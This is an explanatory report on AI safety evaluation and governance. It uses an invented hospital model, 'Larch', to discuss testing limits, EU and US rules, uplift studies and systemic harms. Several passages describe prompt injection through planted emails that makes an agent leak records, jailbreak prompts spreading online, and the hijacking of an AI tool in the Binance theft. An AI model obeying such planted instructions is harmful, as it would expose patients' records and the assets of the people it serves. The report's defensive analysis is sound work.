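Testing can't easily supply the missing numbers. If a system has a true failure rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs about

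*n* = 3 / *p*

tests with no failures. Showing that Larch makes a dangerous error in fewer than one letter in a million would take about three million letters without one. If an expert needed five minutes to check each letter, that would be 250,000 hours of work. The result would apply only to similar patients and to that version of Larch.

Aircraft makers show that a failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours by measuring the failure rates of parts and combining them according to how the parts connect, rather than by flying the three billion hours needed to prove it directly. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nobody can divide Larch's weights into independent parts with known failure rates, so this method works only for the separate safeguards around the model, and only if testers can show that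 those safeguards are independent.

Engine disks are heavy rotating parts that can tear through an aircraft if they break. The FAA accepts that no one can sensibly estimate the chance that a disk will break, so instead of demanding a failure rate, it requires the engine maker to meet set standards for materials, strength and service life. AI regulators could follow this precedent when no one can give a credible failure rate, and require particular safeguards, such as isolated test environments and limits on an agent's permissions. But engineers understand why metal cracks much better than anyone understands why a model misbehaves, so there is less reason to trust that a given set of AI precautions will be enough.

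### Attackers who adapt

Aviation's probabilities describe faults and conditions that arise by chance. The review of the 737 MAX includes an example. For one MCAS failure that it rated hazardous, Boeing's analysis assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only a thousandth of the time. With that allowance, the system itself could fail about once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of one in 10 million:

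(1 in 1,000) × (1 in 10,000) = 1 in 10,000,000

The panel questioned this use of the figure, which isn't standard practice. It can be legitimate to allow for how rare a condition is in aviation, because the weather doesn't depend on an aircraft's weaknesses, but attackers look for weaknesses deliberately. If one prompt in a million gets Larch to help with a weapon, ordinary users may never find it. Once somebody posts it online, the chance that the next attacker will use it is close to 100%.

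A safe record is also weaker evidence about a filter than about a valve. A valve will keep failing in the same ways, but a filter may have a safe record only because nobody skilled has tried to defeat it yet.

Car and medical device regulators also deal with hackers, and they haven't tried to set a permitted probability for attacks. Under United Nations rules that the EU applies, carmakers must manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, which includes watching for new threats and responding to them. This approach is closer to what AI needs, and it fits the safeguard measures discussed earlier, such as the effort needed to find a jailbreak and the time taken to fix one.

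The hospital therefore needs two kinds of evidence. It can estimate how often a tired nurse approves a bad letter by watching a sample of real shifts. It should also assume that an attacker will plant instructions in an email, and test what Larch can reach when that happens.

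## Dividing the work between model providers and deployers

The hospital can observe its own night shifts, but it has no version of Larch without refusals, so it can't find out what the model could do without them. Larch's developer has that version but doesn't know who reads the letters at night. Each can run tests that the other can't, and there are often other companies between them.

### Who can test what

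Suppose a software firm builds the discharge-letter product on Larch and sells it to the hospital. A competing product uses an open-weight model that runs on the servers of a *host*, a company that runs models for other firms.

| Company | What it has | What it can test | What it usually can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch's developer | The weights, a helpful-only version, training records, misuse reports from many customers | Dangerous abilities, refusals, its own filter | How staff use a particular product |
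| Software firm | API access, its own scaffolding and instructions | The finished product on typical cases | Abilities that refusals hide |
| Host of an open model | A copy of the weights, the servers, the requests | Whether its copy works like the original | Who is behind a request, and what they do with the answer |
| Hospital | Patient records, permissions, staff, results for patients | Errors on its own wards, and whether staff catch them | Why the model makes an error |

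A company that hosts an open-weight model can download the weights, but the download doesn't include the developer's helpful-only version or full test records. The host could train the refusals out itself, but it would then have to repeat the developer's elicitation work. The host does need to test the copy its customers use, because nobody else can. Hosts sometimes compress a model to save money, which can change its answers, so the developer's published scores may not describe that copy.

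Answering some questions requires information from several of these companies. If the hospital finds that six letters in 1,000 leave out an allergy, the software firm can check whether its scaffolding dropped the allergy before the record reached Larch. If it didn't, the developer may know whether Larch often misses details in long documents.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the same imbalance. Companies that build a product know where people will use it and how its parts interact, while their suppliers know about coming updates and newly discovered risks. The think tank CERRE published the paper with support from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, so its proposals to limit suppliers' duties warrant some caution.

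### What EU law requires of a model's provider

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. Larch's developer is the provider of a model, and the software firm is the provider of a system built on it. A system's provider has the most duties when the system is *high-risk*, such as one that employers use to analyse job applications.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists developers' duties for general-purpose models. The developer must keep technical documentation covering the testing process and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI. It must also prepare separate documentation for companies that want to build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

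The second set can contain much less about safety. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, size, licence, input formats and training data. It does not include evaluation results, refusal rates or a description of safeguards. Article 53 also requires the documents to give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which seems hard to do without some test results. But a provider that wanted to disclose little could supply only the listed items and argue that this was enough. The software firm would then know how much text Larch can take in but not that it confuses two drugs with similar names.

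Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to prepare either set of documents. The exemption doesn't apply to models with *systemic risk*, which Article 3 of the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale to the products built on them. *Article 55*, in activeMind.legal's wording, also requires providers of these models to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests. They must assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release and use, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

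The European Commission can add models to the systemic-risk list based on criteria that include their number of users and their access to tools. It could therefore add a model because of how people use it, even if the model's weights have not changed.

Providers can use an official Code of Practice to show that they comply. As Bowen and colleagues noted, the Code's second draft required developers to compare risk with and without safeguards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly as its public summary under the Code, commits the company to judging whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. The section on that judgment doesn't commit OpenAI to a side-by-side comparison, so a customer that wants both figures may need to ask for them.

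OpenAI also says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. A customer with access to that record could use it much as a carmaker uses a chip's assumptions of use. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing the model before it. So part of the assessment under a law about models has to take place in the product.

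Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These powers could give the Commission test results that a hospital would never see and might not hear about.

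### When a company becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original used, it should use a third of a standard amount instead. The law firm Freshfields gives that standard amount as 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk.

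Suppose Larch took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A firm would become the provider of its modified version at

(1/3) × 6 × 10²⁵ = 2 × 10²⁵ operations

Fine-tuning Larch with 1% of its original training compute, more than Davidson and colleagues typically found, would take 6 × 10²³ operations. That is about 1/33 of the threshold, but it might be enough to remove Larch's refusals. The rule is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it measures how much computing a modification uses rather than how dangerous the modified model is.

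The Commission still has some room to act. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the one-third figure is only an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a provider needs to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the extra duties for such models.

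A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the hospital started using Larch Chat to rank job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and have to do the required testing and documentation.

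The company that first sold the system must then help. Amendments in 2026 specified that this help can include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the seller clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in Larch Chat's terms could therefore leave the hospital responsible for the tests without the information it needs to run them. The hospital can best protect itself by reading the terms before it uses the product for a new purpose.

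Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Schnurr points out that this is hard in practice. If the software firm has four suppliers and each of those has three of its own, separate agreements with everyone would mean 16 contracts, many with companies the firm has never heard of. An agent may also call a web service whose provider does not know it is part of a high-risk system. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which each company makes agreements with its direct suppliers and passes on what it learns, so the firm would need only four contracts.

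The chain is more workable, but information can get lost along it. If each company passes on an important warning 90% of the time, a warning that has to pass through three companies reaches the hospital about 73% of the time (0.9³). Schnurr also wants suppliers to be able to avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses, unless their conduct shows that they accepted such uses. This exemption is reasonable for a weather service that an agent happens to call, but harder to justify for a model developer, because nobody else can produce the test results that the product's assessors need.

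The original Act set August 2026 as the start date for many high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the package behind the 2026 amendments, changed this. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the package allowed delays until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies should check the amended Article 113 for the date that applies to their system, since many older guides still give the original dates.

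### Rules and proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal law that divides the work this way. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) focuses on developers. CIO Dive reports that it requires them to disclose how they manage risk, and CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation* says it also requires transparency reports. A hospital in California can therefore read how Larch's developer says it handles catastrophic risk, but it learns little from this about errors in discharge letters.

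The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* address *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. The article recommends that evaluators state which attacker they have in mind, what that person can already do, which obstacle the model removes, and which obstacles remain. Customers could use these details to judge whether a test covers their own situation.

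In September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord is only "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The arrangement has since become somewhat firmer, as Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Görgen's objection about public authorities still applies, because an auditor hired by a company cannot replace a regulator.

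OpenAI's October proposal would spread duties more widely, with governments requiring developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This fits the evidence about who can test what, and it would cover hosts, which are easy to overlook in rules written for developers. But control is often shared. If a planted email makes a Larch agent leak records, the developer controls the model's resistance to such instructions, the software firm controls the address list, and the hospital controls the agent's permissions. A rule would have to specify what each must do when the others do their part badly.

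The proposal also uses "deployer" differently from EU law. OpenAI uses the term for organisations that serve models or AI applications to end users, which includes the software firm. Under the EU's AI Act, the software firm is a provider, and the hospital that uses the product is the deployer. A contract that refers to "the deployer's duties" without defining the term could leave each company thinking the other has to do the testing.

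The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* made a related criticism of OpenAI's earlier proposal for a federal framework. It found that the proposal described the framework's legal structure, especially the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depended on.

| Rule or proposal | Who has duties | Force |
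|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models, providers of systems, deployers | Law, with fines |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California law |
| NIST's guidelines | Mainly developers | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's October proposal | Developers, hosts, deployers and users | None yet |

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

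In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal said that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. His account is compatible with the FBI's, but the FBI's focuses on a skilled attacker, who might have found another way in, while Segal's focuses on a company that gave attackers something extra to hijack.

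If Segal is right, tests of the model behind the tool could have helped only a little. A model's developer can measure how often planted instructions succeed but doesn't know what a customer's internal tool can access. Binance could have listed the tool's permissions and credentials and asked what an attacker could do with them. It was also in the best position to test what happened when the tool received malicious instructions.

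The rules above might not have required any of this, since a company's internal tool isn't necessarily a high-risk system under EU law and SB 53 is about developers. OpenAI's proposal would apply more directly because it would make deployers and users responsible for securing what they control. Even that rule might not have prevented the theft, since attackers who spend months on sham interviews can also look for gaps in a company's security tests.

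### A strike that nobody could trace to a model

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system that the software company Palantir supplies with AI features, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

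Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

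All of these statements could be true. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old entry from a database, and a person can make the final decision but rely too heavily on what the software shows. Investigators can tell these possibilities apart only with records of what the system displayed, what the model contributed and what the staff did next. The public doesn't have these records, so it can't judge how much of the blame, if any, belongs to the model.

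Amodei's statement about human decisions works as an assumption of use, and the military is the party that can check it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. The pace still shows why CSIS recommends independent tests of whether human judgment stays meaningful when AI ranks threats and shortens decision time.

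Tests of a model alone can't show what it did in a deployed system. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) mentions that Vals, an evaluation company, found that leading models chose civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school as targets in simulated combat. This finding is a good reason not to let these models choose targets unsupervised, but it isn't evidence that Claude chose the school in Minab.

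Military use also falls largely outside the rules described above. The EU's Act excludes AI systems used only for military purposes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says that new weapons need independent testing before deployment but that AI has no equivalent rules. It adds that legal protections written for military equipment can shield AI companies even from responsibility for risks they should have foreseen. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also address risky uses out of public view. At a minimum, a supplier of models for such uses could require the customer to keep records and let an inspector with the necessary clearance read them after a serious incident.

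### A handover list

Providers could prevent some of these gaps with a short document that goes to each company that builds on a model and then to the deployer. The version below draws on Schnurr's categories of information that suppliers should share, such as known risks, the scope of testing, what triggers failures, logs and updates. The entries for Larch are invented.

| Item | What Larch's developer writes | What the hospital checks |
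|---|---|---|
| Version | The March version, tested from 3 to 20 March | The product uses this version |
| What the developer tested | Hacking, biology, planted instructions in emails, accuracy on English medical notes | Which of its own tasks have no test |
| Configuration | Helpful-only for ability; the shipped model with the developer's filter for jailbreaks; no access to patient records | How the product's tools, instructions and filter differ |
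| Results | Planted emails succeeded in 12 of 1,000 tests | The same test on its own inbox, with its own permissions |
| Assumptions | A qualified person reads every letter | Whether this is true at night and at weekends |
| Known failures | Misses allergies in records over 200 pages | How many patients have such records, and who writes their letters |
| Safeguards | Refusals are in the weights; the filter runs on the developer's servers; approvals are the customer's job | The filter is on, and a named person is responsible for each approval |
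| Logs | The developer keeps requests for 30 days, and customers can't see them | Its own logs cover prompts, actions and approvals for long enough to investigate an error |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of a new version | A fixed set of test cases, run before each change |
| Incidents | Warnings within a day, and a contact for urgent questions | Somebody receives the warnings and can switch the product off |

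The software firm should complete a second copy for its finished product and attach the developer's original, unedited. The hospital can then see the developer's warnings even if the software firm thought they were unimportant. If a host runs the model, the host should add how it has changed the weights and what it has retested.

Blank items on the list are useful too, because they show the hospital where it has to act. If the developer hasn't tested the model on notes in other languages, or won't say whether it has, the hospital has to run that test itself, exclude those notes or choose another product. For an open model whose developer has no duty to supply documents, the host or the software firm can fill in the list using published tests and its own.

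Schnurr distinguishes information that suppliers should send without being asked from information that customers should request. The supplier should tell the hospital about updates and newly found failures, because the hospital can't ask about a problem it has never heard of. The hospital should ask any questions about its own wards. Schnurr worries that suppliers could receive many vague requests. A standard list of questions would reduce this problem because the developer could answer most of them once for all its customers.

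Some answers, such as the details of a working jailbreak, are too sensitive to send to every customer. Schnurr suggests giving these to a regulator or a trusted third party to check, although the AI Act doesn't currently provide for a supplier to do this instead of informing the system's provider. The hospital would then receive the checker's conclusion and be told which version and configuration the checker examined.

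Both companies should make the list part of their contract. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying advanced AI require repeated evaluations, incident reports, audit logs and a new assessment after any material change in performance. A single hospital has less bargaining power than a government, but hospitals that use the same product could negotiate together and share the cost of testing it. Each hospital would still have to check its own permissions and night shifts.

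## Testing effects on people and society

A hospital that observes its own night shifts is testing people as well as software, which few AI assessments do. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts safety tests into three layers according to what they examine. *Capability* tests examine the AI system and its parts, including its training data and filters. *Human interaction* tests examine the people who use the system or see its output. *Systemic impact* tests examine the wider settings the system becomes part of, such as a labour market, a school system or the natural environment.

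For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often Larch writes false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who reads them and whether the product labels AI-written text, so testers have to study readers to find out. Whether the public loses trust in the news also depends on conditions such as whether a country has fact-checkers and news sources that people already rely on.

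Like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse, the scheme is based on the idea that context decides whether an ability leads to harm. But the layers overlap. Someone who spends a day trying to jailbreak Larch Chat is testing the product, but the time it takes also measures how hard misuse is for a person. Testers can work on all three layers at once, and a weak result in one may be a reason to test the next more closely.

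### How few tests look beyond the system

A DeepMind team collected the published safety tests it knew of that had been applied to generative AI by 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of them examined capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The collection left out tests that companies had run but not published, and the team didn't claim it was complete.

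Nobody seems to have repeated the count since, so the best evidence of change is indirect. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

These figures count papers, so they can't be compared with the 85.6%. Part of the gap between safety and ethics also comes from the definitions. Silva counted research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk as safety and research on discrimination as ethics, while the DeepMind team counted discrimination among its safety risks. Even so, a field in which 94% of papers use automated metrics probably runs few experiments on people.

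Company reports aren't filling the gap. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 release reports from developers on how much detail they gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Reporting on bias and the environment had declined. The researchers didn't score reporting on effects on people and society, because those effects depend on how a model is deployed. One developer they interviewed said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. A study of how a model affects patients or newspapers may do none of these.

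*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes system-level and organisational safety audits as still uncommon. The shares may well have changed since 2023, but there is no sign that the gap has closed.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Biology has some of the best evidence on how AI affects the people who use it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked in a laboratory near Boston for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

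The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling two loops of DNA, and using cells and DNA to produce a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

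Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

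The same generation of models looked far more useful on written and programming tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices these kinds of tasks in biology, with or without models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

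On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes.

### What the gap shows

Even before lab work began, novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices often didn't know what to ask for or which answer to believe.

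More of the models' potential benefit was lost in the lab work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

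The gap shows that a high score on a written test can greatly overstate what a beginner will manage in a laboratory. The help may still have been useful, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer whose capability threshold refers to meaningful help for novices couldn't use this result alone to conclude that a model falls below it.

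The result is even weaker evidence about later models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so most of the work relied on older models. A later model that stopped suggesting wrong sequences would remove one obstacle the novices met, and better scaffolding or laboratory robots might also remove obstacles. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The trial could also overstate some dangers, because they supplied materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

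### Testing the person and the AI together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making such experiments routine. They want at least three groups for each task: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The main measure is an *uplift ratio*:

*U* = (score of people with AI) / (score of people without AI)

A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference. A second ratio shows whether the person contributes anything:

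*S* = (score of people with AI) / (the higher of the scores of people alone and AI alone)

On the molecular biology test, *S* is at most 25.3/49.2, or about 0.5. The novices therefore got at most about half of what they could have got by copying the model's answers, a shortfall that a test with only two groups would not have shown.

Applying the first ratio to both biology studies shows how much it depends on the task:

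| Task | Without AI | With AI | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Written questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Designing a virus on paper, with the key publication supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| The core set of laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The third row is a written task where AI didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the publication that described the method, so nobody needed a model to find it. Much of the help in the first two rows may have been with searching.

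Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine earlier tests by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others, and ran no experiment of their own. Five tests reported uplift ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, and the other four reported only that they found no significant difference. Four of the nine didn't give the number of participants, and only one released its data. Two Anthropic tests on planning how to acquire a biological weapon gave ratios of 2.1 and 1.5, apparently for the same model. The tests are too small and varied to show whether one model is more dangerous than another.

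They therefore ask for larger studies, with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. A developer that wants to claim safety should also show that the effect falls inside limits it set in advance, not just report "no significant difference". The range of plausible ratios for Hong and colleagues' core set is 0.24 to 2.62, which makes a fivefold uplift very unlikely but does not rule out a doubling.

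Ruling out a doubling in people's success rate would be expensive. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation gives about 500 people per group to detect a doubling, compared with about 50 to detect a fivefold increase. Whether the larger trial is worth the money depends on the threat model. If 1,000 people were trying to make a pathogen, a doubling would mean 132 successes instead of 66.

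The ratio is also unreliable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody in the group without AI succeeds and somebody in the group with AI does, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign of a new ability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But if each group has ten people and everyone has a 5% chance of success with or without AI, the ratio will still be infinite about a quarter of the time. A report should give both success rates along with the ratio.

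These studies use safe tasks in place of a real attack, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring how similar each safe task is to the dangerous one it replaces, and checking whether results on one safe task predict results on others like it. This is sensible, but drawing conclusions about a real attack from safe tasks will still require judgment.

The hospital could use the same design to measure ordinary mistakes. It would compare letters by doctors alone, by Larch alone, and by doctors who edit Larch's drafts. If the edited letters contain more errors than Larch's own, the doctors are introducing mistakes. If they contain as many errors as Larch's, the doctors are probably approving drafts without reading them properly.

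### Harms that no product test can find

Some harms arise only when many people use a product at once. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check doses, and each checker has a 1% chance of failing badly on any day. If the hospitals use unrelated models, about one checker fails on an average day, and six or more fail on the same day less than once in 1,000 days, so nearby hospitals can usually help.

If all 100 hospitals use Larch and a faulty update breaks every copy, they all fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. The average number of failures is the same, and a test in any one hospital would still show a 1% failure rate. A patient who sought a second opinion at another hospital would also get the same wrong answer. Weidinger and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem, in which widespread use of similar systems makes research and creative work more alike.

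An AI product that finds software flaws can do its job perfectly and still cause trouble. A product test counts each flaw that a model like GPT-6 Cyber finds as a success. Suppose a hospital's IT staff can check and install 40 urgent repairs a month, and AI raises the number they receive from 30 to 100. After six months, 360 known flaws are still unrepaired, and attackers can study the published repairs to learn where the flaws are. If the staff skip the checks to keep up, and one repair in 200 breaks something, they will have an outage every two months, compared with one every seven months at 30 repairs a month. The harm depends on the hospital's staffing and on how many flaws everyone's models find, neither of which is a property of the model under test.

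Other effects are too small to see in a test but large in total. Suppose a companion chatbot raises the share of its users who become seriously isolated from 1% to 1.1%. Among 100 million users, that is 100,000 more isolated people. An experiment would need about 270,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably.

### Usage data, incident reports, surveys and staged release

Developers can learn about some of these harms from usage data. Larch's developer could count how many hospitals depend on one version, or how often people ask for medical advice at night. But its records don't show what people did with the answers, they leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, and they are hard for outsiders to get. Weidinger and Isaac give outsiders the main responsibility for systemic tests. That makes sense because no company can see a whole economy, but it works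 only if companies share summaries of their usage.

Incident reports reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, as the Hugging Face break-in did. They seldom show how common a failure is, because that also depends on the number of users. Twenty reports among 1,000 users suggest a much higher rate than 20 among a million. Reports may also rise only because reporting has become easier. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, treats collections of incidents as signs of coming risk and says that evidence of harm at scale, confirmed by studies of people, is still missing.

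Surveys can reach people whose AI use no company records. They are a good way to find out which tools people use and how much they trust them, but a poor way to find out whether a tool works. During the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had helped. In the written study, novices with AI who said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average. A survey of nurses should therefore ask whether they checked the last letter against the patient's record, rather than whether Larch makes them more accurate.

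Staged release can show cause and effect if the provider chooses at random who goes first. Suppose the hospital gives Larch to a random half of its wards in March and the rest in September. In the wards that start in March, the rate of letters that leave out an allergy falls from 12 per 1,000 to 8. In the wards still waiting, it falls from 12 to 11, perhaps because of a new training course. Larch's share of the improvement is then about three letters per 1,000 rather than four.

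A staged release also limits how many people an unexpected harm can affect. It works less well for harms that appear only at full scale, since a flaw-finding tool with 50 customers might not create a backlog anywhere. The provider should therefore widen access in steps and wait at each step for about as long as the harm would take to appear.

### Evidence that arrives too late

For some harms, evidence from use comes too late because the first incident is already a disaster. If somebody uses Larch to release a dangerous pathogen, an incident report won't undo it, and nobody can recall published weights after discovering a problem in a survey. For these harms, developers have to base release decisions on tests of ability and safeguards, even though a written test may overstate the danger.

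Experiments on people can come before release, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how the two were related in past trials, and running a new trial only if the prediction exceeds a set threshold. This is worth trying, but there are too few good trials to learn from. In the two biology studies, nearly the same models had ratios between 0.8 and 5.4, so a prediction would depend heavily on which tasks went into it.

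The objection is much weaker for harms that build up slowly and can be reversed. A backlog of repairs grows over months, and the companies whose models find the flaws can report the most serious ones first and agree on a pace with the people who fix them. Doctors who have stopped reading drafts can start again. Late evidence of such harms is useful as long as somebody has decided beforehand what result would lead to a change. Otherwise, the product may be so widely used by the time the evidence arrives that nobody wants to act on it.

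### Separating AI from everything else

Weidinger and colleagues accept that systemic effects are hard to assess because societies and economies are complicated and noisy. If trust in newspapers falls in a year when chatbots spread, an election and a scandal may also be to blame. Hospitals can solve this problem by introducing AI in stages in random order, but a country where every employer adopts AI in the same year has no comparison group. Researchers can compare regions that adopted AI at different times, although early adopters usually differ in other ways too.

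Some harms are easier to trace to AI than others. When a software patch causes an outage at a hospital, the hospital's logs usually show which patch was responsible, and the software's maker often knows whether an AI found the flaw it fixed. There is no comparable record of why people stopped trusting a newspaper. Claims about AI's effects on polarisation or trust therefore deserve much more doubt than claims about outages, even when both come from the same kind of data.

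Assessors can partly avoid both objections by measuring exposure instead of waiting for harm. Before anything fails, a health ministry can count how many hospitals in a region rely on one model and measure how long they wait for urgent repairs. If 90 of 100 hospitals use Larch to check doses, the ministry already has reason to require a backup that runs on a different model, or to make the developer update ten hospitals at a time.
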